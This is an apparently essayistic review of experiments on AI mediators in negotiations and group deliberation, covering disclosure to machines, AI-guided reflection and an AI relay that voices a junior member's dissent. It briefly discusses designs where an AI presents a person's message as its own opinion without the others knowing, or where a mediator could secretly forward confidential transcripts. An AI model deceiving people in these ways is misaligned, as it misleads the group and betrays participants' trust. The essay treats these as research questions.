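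In the control group, the pair's deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could read the deal and the chat, but not the confidential instructions that described each character's situation. Participants could paste in any part of these instructions. The system then used both interviews to draft a new deal, which participants saw beside the old one and privately accepted or refused. Yang and Nyarko call the system an Information Fiduciary, meaning a third party that must not use what people tell it against them. Legal scholars dispute whether digital services can bear such duties.

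Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants who had the AI stage rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than the control group did (5.64 versus 4.90). They also rated the deal 0.71 points fairer and the process 0.64 points more satisfying, but they did not find the deal clearer or easier to carry out.

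The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added terms about when the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and cover the fees, or what the seller would guarantee. Every proposal contained such terms, but only 12 of these pairs and 8 of the 83 control pairs had included any in their first deal. The AI avoided a new round of haggling over the extra gain by leaving the price alone. But a mediator that never changes the price will miss trades in which one side needs to be paid for agreeing to a term that benefits the other.

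Earlier software had much less success at improving deals already struck. In *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997), a program suggested better deals from preferences that each side had entered as numbers. The software as a whole helped, with 29 of the 68 pairs who used it finding a deal that created joint gains, compared with 4 of the 34 who bargained face to face or by email. But only three of the 14 pairs who reached the post-settlement stage with a deal that could be improved went on to improve it. Yang and Nyarko also cite a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues of a web-based system called Inspire, in which 21 of 163 such pairs ended up with a better deal.

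Yang and Nyarko blame the design of these systems. People's preferences had shifted during bargaining, but the programs still used numbers from before it. Accepting a suggestion also meant reopening talks with the other side, which people disliked. A language model can collect people's current preferences and draft the new deal, so they only have to accept or reject it.

That explanation is plausible, but the raw percentages exaggerate the AI's advantage. In the first study, only 6 of the 14 pairs reopened their deals, and half of those succeeded. In the second, 52 of the 163 pairs did, and 40% of those succeeded. By contrast, everyone in Yang and Nyarko's AI group who reached a deal went on to the second stage. The older programs could also check a new deal against each side's stated preferences, while Yang and Nyarko counted a proposal as an improvement if both people accepted it.

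### Accepting a proposal without confiding in the AI

Yang and Nyarko did not measure disclosure. They had another model sort the interviews by topic and record whether each person wanted the thing in question, but they did not compare the interviews with what participants had told each other or with the confidential instructions. That comparison would be worth making, because the instructions would let a researcher see how much more participants disclosed in the interview than in the chat.

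Judging by the topic counts, many of the ideas probably came from the AI. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other topic, but only 29 people clearly wanted it. The AI interviewer was instructed to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised this one in many cases. Answering yes or no to a suggestion reveals something about a person's interests, but it takes less candor than volunteering a secret.

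The acceptance rate could also have been high even if nobody had confided anything in the interviews. Almost anyone buying a domain would want a payment date and somebody responsible for the transfer, and a capable model could have added both after reading the chat. Participants knew in advance that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus depended on the price and the other terms, so a longer deal may have looked like a safe way to earn more.

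The control group had no second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from the effects of competent drafting or a few minutes of extra attention. Yang and Nyarko concede that attention, or just hearing that an offer is "win-win", may explain part of the rise in satisfaction, and they suggest giving the control group a comparable conversation. Isolating confidentiality would require giving some participants the same interview but telling them that the other side would read it. If they revealed as much as those promised confidentiality, the promise had no effect on disclosure. Another group could receive a proposal that the AI had drafted without interviewing anyone.

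Drafting skill is a serious rival explanation. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human mediators did. Sellers also scored more points with the AI than with a human mediator when the dispute left much room for joint gains.

The participants had little reason to hide anything. They read that they were not competing with their partner for the bonus and that both could earn one. They still had something to bargain over, since a low price was bad for the seller, but at most $3 was at stake and the secrets belonged to fictional characters. Pasting a teacher's role sheet into a chat window carries much less risk than telling a mediator that your company is running out of cash.

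Knowing about the second stage may also have changed how people negotiated in the first. Someone who expects an AI to refine the deal might leave out details or bargain harder over the price, since that price becomes the fallback. There is no sign that people left out details, as the AI group's first deals included extra terms slightly more often than the control group's. It is unknown whether the parties were less open with each other, so candor with the AI might come at the expense of candor between them.

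### Groups with no deal to fall back on

A group that is still deliberating usually has nothing like a signed contract. Until the hiring committee decides, the junior member has no agreed outcome to fall back on when rejecting a worse one. The committee could create one with a provisional vote. An AI would then hear each member in private and propose a change, which would take effect only if all four accepted.

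Disclosing interests to an AI after a deal is struck could work well for decisions with several parts. Four department heads who have agreed on a budget may each want a trade, such as office space for an earlier hire, that they never mentioned for fear of losing both. A committee that can appoint only one leader has less to trade. If the senior members have outvoted a junior member and would veto the other candidate, the junior member might get a review after six months but not a different choice. Being able to veto changes makes it safe to disclose an interest, but it also lets the majority keep its decision despite a good argument against it. If the junior member's objection is to change anyone's mind about the candidates, the group needs to hear it before the vote.

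Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as groups grow. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, which involved selling a web domain, individuals accepted the AI's proposal 93% of the time. If group members were equally willing and decided independently, a group of four would accept unanimously about 74% of the time, and a group of ten about 47%. People who disagree on principle would probably accept less often than the participants did.

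A junior committee member's main reason for silence remains after a decision is settled, because a boss can punish dissent as easily after a vote as before it. A buyer is safer after a deal, since the seller can do much less with the buyer's deadline once the price is fixed. The junior would be in a similar position only after the seniors had set the junior's bonus, and even then they could cut the next year's. In a committee of four, a private veto of the AI's proposal is as easy to trace as an anonymous objection, so a junior who would have praised the seniors' candidate to stay out of trouble may accept the proposal for the same reason.

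## Whether people tell a machine more than they tell a person

Private AI interviews help a group only if people tell the AI things they would have kept from a human mediator or from one another. Yang and Nyarko's negotiation experiment had no human interviewer, so we can't tell whether participants would have told a person less. Other researchers have compared what people tell machines with what they tell human interviewers since 1969, though for a long time the machine only displayed a questionnaire on a screen.

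### Nobody watching

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments, published up to 1994, that compared what people disclosed by computer with what they disclosed on paper or in a face-to-face interview. Topics ranged from consumer complaints to criminal records. People disclosed more to the computer, by an average of 0.33 standard deviations (d = 0.33). With a gap of that size, about 63% of people answering by computer disclose more than the average person answering on paper or in an interview. The results varied a lot, and the average fell to 0.21 without six outlying studies.

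Computers increased disclosure by 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews, but by only 0.20 compared with paper forms. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper forms also do. The computer's advantage was larger for sensitive questions, such as those about mental health or illegal activity (0.35, compared with 0.16 for other questions). This fits the idea that people worried about what someone would think of them.

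The effect also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published by 1982 to significantly less in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler wondered whether this was because people had grown used to computers or lost their awe of them, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults. The software had also changed. Early questionnaires often didn't let people go back and edit their answers, so some of the early disclosure may have been answers people would have crossed out on paper.

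Those forms could not hold a conversation. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, tested an animated interviewer that asked people aloud about topics such as their sleep, nodded and expressed sympathy. The experimenters told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person chose the interviewer's responses in some sessions and software chose them in the rest. This design separates the effect of believing that a person is listening from the effect of a person actually choosing the responses.

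Participants who believed that a computer was in charge reported less fear of the interviewer's judgement than the others did (16.5 versus 18.6 on a questionnaire). They also did less to make themselves look good (56.3 versus 59.8 on a scale measuring this). Whether a person or software was really in control made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the people in the other room complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

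The effects are modest. Self-presentation differed by 0.37 standard deviations. The paper reports a difference of 0.75 for fear, but its test statistic implies about 0.39. The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 people recruited, partly because the experimenters dropped anyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. People who doubted that a computer was in control may have differed from those who doubted that a person was, in which case dropping both groups could have biased the comparison.

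Both scores also come from questionnaires, which record how people felt, not what they disclosed. *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2025) describes a journal version of the study that used human raters and facial-expression software. Both measures indicated that people were more willing to open up, and to show sadness, when they thought the interviewer was automated.

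If candor depends on what people believe about their privacy, they could be as open with a mediator that secretly forwards its transcripts to a manager as with a confidential one, until somebody finds out. Weisband and Kiesler had already worried about this "illusion of privacy", which they saw as a cheap way to get sensitive information out of people.

Making the machine more human may also undo some of the benefit. Pickard and Roster (2020) asked 158 students sensitive questions through a recorded voice, an animated character with a face, or a human interviewer. Students disclosed more to the recorded voice than to the character or the interviewer, which did not differ significantly from each other. Gratch and colleagues hoped that a sympathetic character would combine the warmth of a person with the safety of a form, but they also cite work by Vardoulakis in which social desirability bias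 grew as patients kept talking to a virtual human and shrank as they kept using a text-based system. Plain text may therefore work better for an AI that talks to the same team every week.

### Why people sometimes say more to a human

In several experiments, people told a machine no more than they told a person, or told it less. In *Digital Confessions*, 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot, with either low or high empathy. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether they had talked to a human or a chatbot.

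Such a result is hard to interpret if the human communicates by text, because people may not be sure who is typing. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how far they agreed that they had been chatting with a machine. The average rating was 5.92 among people who had talked to a chatbot, 5.12 among those who had talked to a human through a computer, and 3.10 among those who had met a human face to face. If disclosure depends on whether people believe they are talking to a machine, the first two groups should disclose similar amounts.

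*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment in which Guy Laban and colleagues tested whether calling a chatbot human changes what people tell it. Twenty-two adults answered questions about their health, work, social life and goals from two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Their answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, so it isn't obvious that they were more guarded with it.

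A larger study by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 492 students did a 15-minute exercise in which strangers get to know each other by answering increasingly personal questions. Their partner's replies had been prepared in advance, some by real students and others by PaLM 2, a Google language model, playing fictional students. When participants thought the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students. They felt less close and wrote shorter answers when they thought the partner was an AI.

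The model probably did well because its replies disclosed more personal detail. Kleinert and colleagues used software to count words about the self, emotions and social life, and the AI's replies scored 38.0 on this measure, compared with 32.3 for the students' replies. People also felt closer to partners who disclosed more, although the correlation was weak (0.24). An AI mediator could copy this only by making up a life story, which would be at odds with encouraging honesty.

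In these last two experiments, people mostly discussed things they had little reason to hide, such as their goals. Opening up to a machine is less frightening than opening up to a person, but people also have less reason to do it, because talking to a person is pleasant and might lead to a friendship. We would therefore expect people to say less to a machine when the topic isn't frightening, and this is roughly what happened.

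Experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang support this explanation. As Vereckey reports in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, they asked 965 people to imagine having a large credit card debt and to choose between a human adviser and an AI. Most people preferred the human if the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, but not if it came from frivolous spending. In another experiment, people described an embarrassing money or computer problem of their own and were paid more for disclosing more. They tried to justify themselves 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI.

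Shame doesn't fully explain how much people disclose. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, disclosure scores were highest for a human doctor, lower for a doctor who used an AI system, and lowest for an AI system alone. Scores were lower for psychiatry than for other fields of medicine whoever the patient was dealing with, including the AI alone, even though psychiatry is where we would most expect shame to make patients tell a machine more. Patients want a diagnosis as well as a sympathetic listener, and many may see little point in telling their symptoms to something they don't trust to treat them.

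### When lying pays

In most of these studies, nobody could profit from a lie. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, however, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had 468 students in Zurich toss a coin ten times at home and paid them 2 Swiss francs for each toss they reported as successful. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports would average 50% successes, so the researchers could estimate cheating across a group. If students report a share p of their tosses as successful, the share of unsuccessful tosses that they misreport is 2p − 1.

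Students who called the experimenter misreported 7.6% of their unsuccessful tosses, while those who filled in an online form misreported 23.4%. Speaking instead of typing does not fully explain the difference, because students who typed their results to a live experimenter misreported 11.8%, and those who spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices misreported 20.2%. The experimenters knew every student's name in every condition, so the form and the automated system offered no extra anonymity. But students who used them had no person on the other end when they reported.

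The students who reported to a machine were also less careful about seeming honest. About 21% of them claimed eight or more successes out of ten, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person. If everyone had told the truth, the expected share would have been 5.5%.

People may both disclose more to a machine and lie to it more because they care less about its opinion of them, though the two findings seem to conflict. An embarrassing truth and a suspicious lie can both lower another person's opinion of you, so both are easier to tell a machine.

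Suppose a heavy drinker would lose 5 units of face by admitting it to a nurse, or 1 unit by denying it and looking evasive. Lying also causes 2 units of private discomfort, whoever is listening. A student, by contrast, can report four successes honestly without shame. Claiming nine would bring the student extra money worth 4 units, but also a 5-unit loss of face for looking like a cheat and the same private discomfort. If a machine reduces every loss of face to a fifth, the payoffs are as follows.

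| | To a person | To a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drinker admits it | −5 | −1 |
| Drinker denies it | −3 | −2.2 |
| Student reports four successes | 0 | 0 |
| Student claims nine successes | −3 | +1 |

The drinker lies to the nurse but tells the machine the truth, while the student lies to the machine but tells a person the truth. People should therefore be more honest with a machine when the truth is more embarrassing than the lie, and less honest with it when they could gain from a lie they would be ashamed to tell a person.

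Group decisions can put people in both positions. A team member who hasn't understood the proposal, or who made the mistake under discussion, is in the drinker's position and might well admit it to an AI. A department head asked how much money a project needs is in the student's position, and may find it easier to pad the figure on a screen than in front of a colleague. The Zurich experiment used a form and a recording from 2013 and 2014. A current AI could ask the department head for a breakdown, which might make padding harder, but the experiment didn't test machines that asked questions.

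Nearly all the evidence that people open up to machines concerns embarrassment, but the junior on the hiring committee is mainly afraid of the boss, so the junior's behavior is harder to predict. A junior who suspects that the seniors will see the answers still has a bonus to protect, and may even find it easier to praise the seniors' preferred candidate insincerely to a machine than to a person.

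### Interviews that change the answers

A conversational AI can ask people to explain themselves, which a form can't do well. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,243 Americans in December 2024. Everyone gave their views on whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. Some people only ticked boxes. A second group ticked boxes and then answered a written question about why they held that position. The others talked to an AI before, after or instead of ticking boxes, and the AI could ask up to three follow-up questions.

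People wrote more than twice as much when the AI interviewed them as when they answered the written question, with about 70 extra words on immigration and 57 on tariffs. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The interviews lengthened the survey from about 6 minutes to 14, yet participants were almost as satisfied with it.

The extra reasons are useful to a group that has too few. But people had not necessarily been hiding them, since anyone asked three more questions will probably say more. There was also no human interviewer for comparison, so a patient person with the same list of questions might have done just as well.

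The interview also changed some of the opinions it was meant to record. Later in the survey, the researchers asked the same two questions again. People who had ticked a box and then explained themselves to the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration than people who had only ticked boxes, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. Their answers also became more extreme on average, by 0.064 points on a seven-point scale for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. These shifts are tiny, and explaining an answer may be enough to produce them, even without an AI. Answers on immigration moved by a similar amount (0.057) after the plain written question, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

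The order of the questions had a larger effect. People who talked to the AI before ticking any boxes were 0.35 points more supportive of legal status for undocumented immigrants than the other groups were. There was no such shift on tariffs. Perhaps people thought of considerations they would otherwise have missed, or the AI's questions nudged them. They may also have wanted to seem kind after several minutes of conversation about immigrants, which would be social desirability bias toward a machine. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

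Private interviews are harder to use as a measure of what people really think because the interview itself may shape their views. If a hiring committee's AI talks with a junior member for ten minutes and then records a preference, some of that preference may have formed during the conversation. An easy precaution is to write down each member's view before the AI asks its first question. The view after the interview may be better considered, but the mediator shouldn't present it as what the person thought all along.

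### Taking private thoughts into a group

A group benefits from what people tell an AI only if it reaches the discussion. One way is for people to raise it themselves after working out in private what they want to say. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three disputed policies by text: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

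Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. It helped them set out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Li and colleagues scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate debates. Scores are higher when participants justify their positions, treat other people and their arguments with respect, and look for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the outset, among which the chatbot groups scored 0.38 higher than the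 video groups. Groups that agreed from the start scored about the same however they had prepared.

The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, did both the coaching and the judging, so its ratings might have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its ratings with those of a second Google model and had people check 108 messages. They found good agreement, which makes this bias less of a concern.

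But the index measures the quality of a discussion, not its candor. The participants were also anonymous strangers with no power over one another's pay, so they had little reason to hold back. A junior employee who has rehearsed an objection with a chatbot may put it better if they raise it, but raising it is as risky as before.

Researchers could learn more about candor from the data than the published analysis reports. Each participant in the chatbot groups had a private conversation and a group discussion, and both were transcribed. A researcher could list the doubts that people admitted to the chatbot and count how many came up in the group discussion. Repeating the experiment with colleagues, or with a reward for agreeing with a majority, would show whether people shared fewer of their doubts with the group when they had a reason to keep quiet.

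People who talked to the chatbot also changed their minds earlier. About 30% of them had changed their rating of the policy by the time the discussion began, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. This is reassuring about how far opinions moved, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot influenced which reasons people found convincing.

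### Who stays away

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay. Town meetings and staff consultations often depend on volunteers, some of whom may stay away if an AI is involved.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising arguments, checking facts or dealing with disruption. The researchers randomly attributed three to an AI and three to humans. After each description, they asked how interested the person would be in joining such a session, whether the person trusted the process, and whether it would make it hard for people like them to be heard.

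People were less willing to take part in a discussion when an AI facilitated it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It was smaller among people who thought that AI benefits society or who tended to see human qualities in machines, and larger among people who worried about AI's risks. Unlike older gaps in political participation, this one does not follow education and social background.

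The survey measured interest in hypothetical events, which only loosely predicts who would attend. None of the tasks was a confidential interview, and some people who dislike the idea of an AI moderator might still rather tell an AI than a human facilitator that they disagree with their boss.

In a small study, *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI phoned 104 members of an American survey panel who normally did surveys by telephone and had not opted out of automated ones. Seventy picked up. The AI said at the start that it was an AI, and 29 of the 70 (41%) hung up during this introduction. Thirty finished the survey. The study had no human callers for comparison, so we can't say how many of the 29 objected to the AI and how many just didn't want to do a survey. In an earlier round with a clumsier version of the system, 58% hung up during the introduction,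 so some of the reluctance may fade as the technology improves.

Losing participants matters most when their opinions differ from those of the people who stay. If a city used an AI to consult residents about facial recognition by the police, the people most worried about AI would be the most likely to decline. The city would then underestimate the opposition, even if everyone who took part were completely candid.

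Offering a human interviewer as an alternative would keep more of these people in, but those who chose the human would then differ in other ways from those who chose the machine. In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues had students report one round of coin tosses in the same way and then choose between a call and an online form for another round. The students split almost evenly, but for each extra success they had claimed in the first round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. Sussman and Yang's work suggests that people with something embarrassing to admit would also choose the machine. A department head who asks to discuss the budget with the AI may want to confess to an overspend or to pad next year's request, and no one could tell which from the choice alone.

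## Passing dissent through an AI to hide its author

A private objection has no effect until someone raises it with the group. When a junior member is afraid to do so, an AI relay raises it for them, in the AI's words and under the AI's name.

### How the disguise works

An ordinary anonymous comment box would not hide the only junior member of a four-person committee. Even when anyone in a group could have written a comment, people are fairly good at guessing who did. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, had 124 business students discuss privacy at work through software that hid their names. The students were in 32 teams of three to five that had worked together for months. When they later guessed who had written a sample of the comments, 60% of their guesses were right, compared with 35% expected by chance. They could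 skip comments they were unsure about, and counting skips as misses lowers their success rate to 43%. Wrong guesses can also do harm, since a boss may punish someone for a comment they didn't write.

Rewording removes phrasing that might identify an author, but an unsigned objection in any wording still shows that somebody disagrees. The relay that Lee and colleagues built avoids this by having the AI object regularly, whether or not a person has. After every eight turns of the group chat, the AI posts a comment labelled as its own. Normally the model, GPT-4o, summarises what most of the group seems to agree on and then writes a polite question or counterargument. If a private message from the junior is waiting, the model instead rewrites that message as its own opinion and posts it. The seniors know that an AI is taking part, but not that the junior can write to it.

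The seniors therefore cannot tell from the AI's objection whether anyone disagrees, because the AI would have objected anyway. The relay hides the junior's reason among the AI's own, much as the factory survey hid real complaints among random ones. The less the junior's reason resembles the others, the easier it is to trace. If the AI suddenly mentions a client's complaint that only the junior had heard about, the seniors will know where it came from. The disguise also depends on the seniors not knowing about the private channel, which raises the separate question of whether it deceives them.

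### Anonymous dissent before language models

In the 1980s, designers began building group decision support systems, software that let people in a meeting type comments at the same time and read one another's on a screen, usually without names. The designers hoped anonymity would free people from the pressure to conform and so improve their decisions.

Anonymity has made people more outspoken in studies of groups. *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, a 1990 experiment by Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, found that anonymous members made more comments than named ones, were more critical and probing, and built more on other people's ideas. A decade later, *Social processes and group decision making*, by Postmes and Lea, combined the results of 12 investigations. The only reliable effect of anonymity was more contributions, especially critical ones, and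 there was no sign that anonymous groups performed better. Postmes and Lea argue that the effects of anonymity depend on the situation and the group's norms, and that it does not simply remove a group's influence over its members.

McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997), in *The Eyes Have It*, studied people in the junior's position more directly. Groups made an investment decision with the relevant facts divided among their members. Members with a minority opinion argued for it most often when they typed anonymously, but their arguments influenced private opinions and group decisions most when everyone met face to face. Typing, rather than anonymity, may explain some of the lost influence. Haines, Hough and colleagues (2014), in *Anonymity in computer-mediated communication*, also found that people offered more contrarian ideas when they were anonymous, but that those ideas had less influence.

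### Three seniors and one junior

Lee and colleagues tested their relay on 96 Koreans with an average age of 27, in 24 groups of four. In each group, they randomly assigned three people to be seniors and one to be a junior, and the chat showed these labels beside every message. They told the juniors that their pay would depend on the seniors' evaluation. At the end, the seniors met to decide whether the junior deserved a bonus, but everyone received the same 20,000 won.

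Seniors were also told they were responsible for the company's long-term stability and reputation, while juniors were told to prove their worth through bold decisions with visible results. These instructions produced real disagreement. On a seven-point scale, seniors rated the safe option 5.3 in one task and 5.9 in the other, and juniors rated the risky option 6.0 and 5.0.

Each group made two decisions, one about promoting a team leader and one about choosing a contractor, with 20 minutes for each. Every group made one decision without an AI. For the other, half the groups had an AI that posted only its own counterarguments, and half had the relay, which mixed these counterarguments with the junior's reworded messages. As well as comparing groups, the study could therefore compare each junior with and without an AI, but only 12 juniors used the relay.

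| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments only | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they had influenced the outcome (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the decision (1 to 7) | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

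The juniors felt less safe with the relay than with no AI. Lee and colleagues estimate the drop at 1.4 points, which is large on a seven-point scale, after allowing for differences between individuals. They measured safety with a single question about how comfortable people felt expressing their opinions in the group. The seniors averaged between 5.8 and 6.2 on it in all three conditions.

The comparison between the relay and the counterarguments alone is less reliable, because it involves two different sets of 12 juniors whose answers varied widely. A gap of 0.9 points in safety could easily arise by chance between groups that small. Satisfaction with how the group had reached its decision was 2.9 with the relay and 4.9 with counterarguments only, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

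Lee and colleagues describe the relay as increasing participation, but the evidence is weak. The juniors wrote longer messages, not more of them, and even that increase was statistically doubtful. Seniors in the relay groups also typed more than seniors in groups without an AI (611 characters compared with 537), although they had no private channel, so something else about those discussions may have made everyone write more. The researchers also counted messages and characters, not objections, so the extra text could have been anything from new criticism to longer arguments for the seniors' view.

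*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), by two members of the team, reports that about 80% of decisions across the three conditions followed the seniors' preference. It concludes that neither kind of AI was enough to change what groups decided. That may be right, but groups made only 12 decisions under each kind of AI, so one different decision would shift the percentage for that kind by about eight points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

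### Why the relay backfired

Interviews after the experiment suggest an explanation. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and another said that the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Seniors could ignore the AI just as easily in the groups that had only counterarguments, but there they weren't dismissing a junior's opinion. In the relay groups, the junior watched the seniors dismiss the junior's own opinion, and couldn't defend it openly without taking the risk that the relay was supposed to remove. One junior had expected the AI's backing to win the idea more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

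Hiding the author causes this problem. When a colleague objects, the others learn that someone who knows the work has doubts, and that they may have to work with an unhappy colleague if they press on. They learn neither from an AI that objects to everything, so the seniors can judge only the argument itself. A relay should therefore work better for something they can check, such as a contractor's record of missed deadlines, than for a judgement such as "I don't think she can lead this team", whose weight depends on who makes it.

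The software probably weakened the objections further. It instructed the model to put its view gently, ask what others thought, and avoid repeating earlier criticisms, though someone in a minority often needs to make the same point more than once. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which visible, consistent dissent reduced the pressure to conform. Seniors noticed that the AI kept shifting its position, and some came to see it as merely contrarian.

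The relay could also be slow. Relay groups sent about 65 messages in 20 minutes, so if each message counted as a turn, the AI spoke about eight times. A junior who wanted to answer a senior through the relay might wait more than two minutes, and by then the conversation had often moved on. Juniors also had to read the task, follow the chat and decide what to say openly and what to say to the AI. Some found this tiring, and one complained that the AI had made their idea sound too formal.

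Lee and colleagues suggest letting people see, edit and approve the AI's wording, and choose whether to post it at once or wait for the next topic. The relay would then represent the junior more faithfully, but the seniors would still think the message was the AI's own.

It is hard to know how the relay would affect a real junior. The participants received their opinions from an instruction sheet, so being ignored may have hurt them less than it would hurt someone who had thought about the candidates for weeks. They also had less to fear, and a person who could lose a job might be grateful for a disguise that frustrated these volunteers. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how powerful the seniors seemed to the juniors. They warn that Koreans may respond differently from people in countries where deference to seniority is weaker. The participants were also strangers in short text chats, without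 the history that colleagues share.

### An AI that objects on its own behalf

The version of the AI that posted only counterarguments took the role of devil's advocate in place of a person. People in that role may fall out with powerful colleagues even though the group asked them to object. An AI has no career to damage, but this version can't express doubts that a member has kept quiet about, which the relay is meant to do.

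Juniors reported feeling less marginalised with this AI than with none, and they were more satisfied with the decision, but they did not feel any safer speaking up. One junior was glad to no longer be the only one who stood out. Like the fellow dissenter in Asch's experiments, the AI meant that the junior was not dissenting alone, but it did not protect the bonus, so it is unsurprising that juniors felt no safer.

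ArgumentBot, which Vuk and colleagues built to raise arguments missing from a discussion, also speaks on its own behalf, but it is not designed to oppose whatever the group thinks. The researchers compiled its arguments by asking 66 experts across Europe about the use of AI in healthcare. In two experiments in 2024, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain, they varied whether the bot appeared to be an ordinary participant or a moderator. The second experiment also varied whether the bot's name revealed that it was an AI.

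In the second experiment, groups without the bot voiced an average of 15.4 distinct arguments. Groups with the bot voiced 17.4 when it was called a moderator and 16.6 when it was called an AI moderator. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two labels. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, with or without the AI label, it had no significant effect on how many arguments each person mentioned.

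This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' study, in which seniors ignored the AI because it was an AI, but the participants were in different situations. The seniors had a position to defend and the power to defend it, while the people in Vuk and colleagues' experiments were equals with no decision to make, and few of them had strong reasons to resist a new argument about AI in healthcare. The studies also measured different things. Someone who repeats the bot's argument to reject it has still mentioned it, so a group can voice more arguments without giving any of them much weight.

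ArgumentBot did not make participation more even either. Participants had to contribute to get paid, which may have left few silent people for the bot to encourage. In the second experiment, participants who had the bot felt that people had less opportunity to contribute than participants without it did. Vuk and colleagues suspect that the bot's remarks sometimes interrupted the discussion, which lasted only ten minutes.

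A prepared list also limits what such a bot can add. The list included expert and mainstream arguments but no fringe ones, so people with unusual views may have felt even less represented. A hiring committee has no panel of 66 experts on its two candidates. A bot could still ask what the group would do if the experienced candidate left within a year, but it couldn't report that the committee's junior member had heard this candidate talk about leaving.

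### Help with the wording only

An AI can also help people disagree without hiding who wrote the message. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tried this in October 2022 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and let them argue by text. In some pairs, one person had an assistant that held back a message before it was sent and offered three ways to rephrase it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to hold it, and one made the message more polite. The writer could choose any of the three, edit it, or send the original.

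The 1,574 participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The assistant improved people's ratings of the conversation and made them more willing to respect their opponents' views, particularly when their partner had the assistant. It did not systematically change positions on gun policy. Many people left early, and only 44% were in conversations that reached the intended length, so Argyle and colleagues estimated the effect separately by the number of suggestions a conversation had time for.

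Enríquez and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that AI can improve how citizens communicate without influencing what they believe. The results on attitudes support that reading. However, the rewritten messages may have expressed less disagreement than the originals, since they contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement. Argyle and colleagues checked that the rewording had not changed the topics under discussion, but a message can still be about background checks while objecting to them less firmly. This kind of rewording may not help a junior employee who already softens every criticism of the boss.

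The design avoids the relay's main problems. The writer decides what to send and gets the credit for it, and the other person knows that a human holds the view. It should help people who keep quiet because they are afraid of giving offence or can't find the right words. It wouldn't help someone who fears losing a bonus, because a polite signed objection is as easy to punish as a rude one. The experiment couldn't test this, because the pairs who argued about guns had no power over each other.

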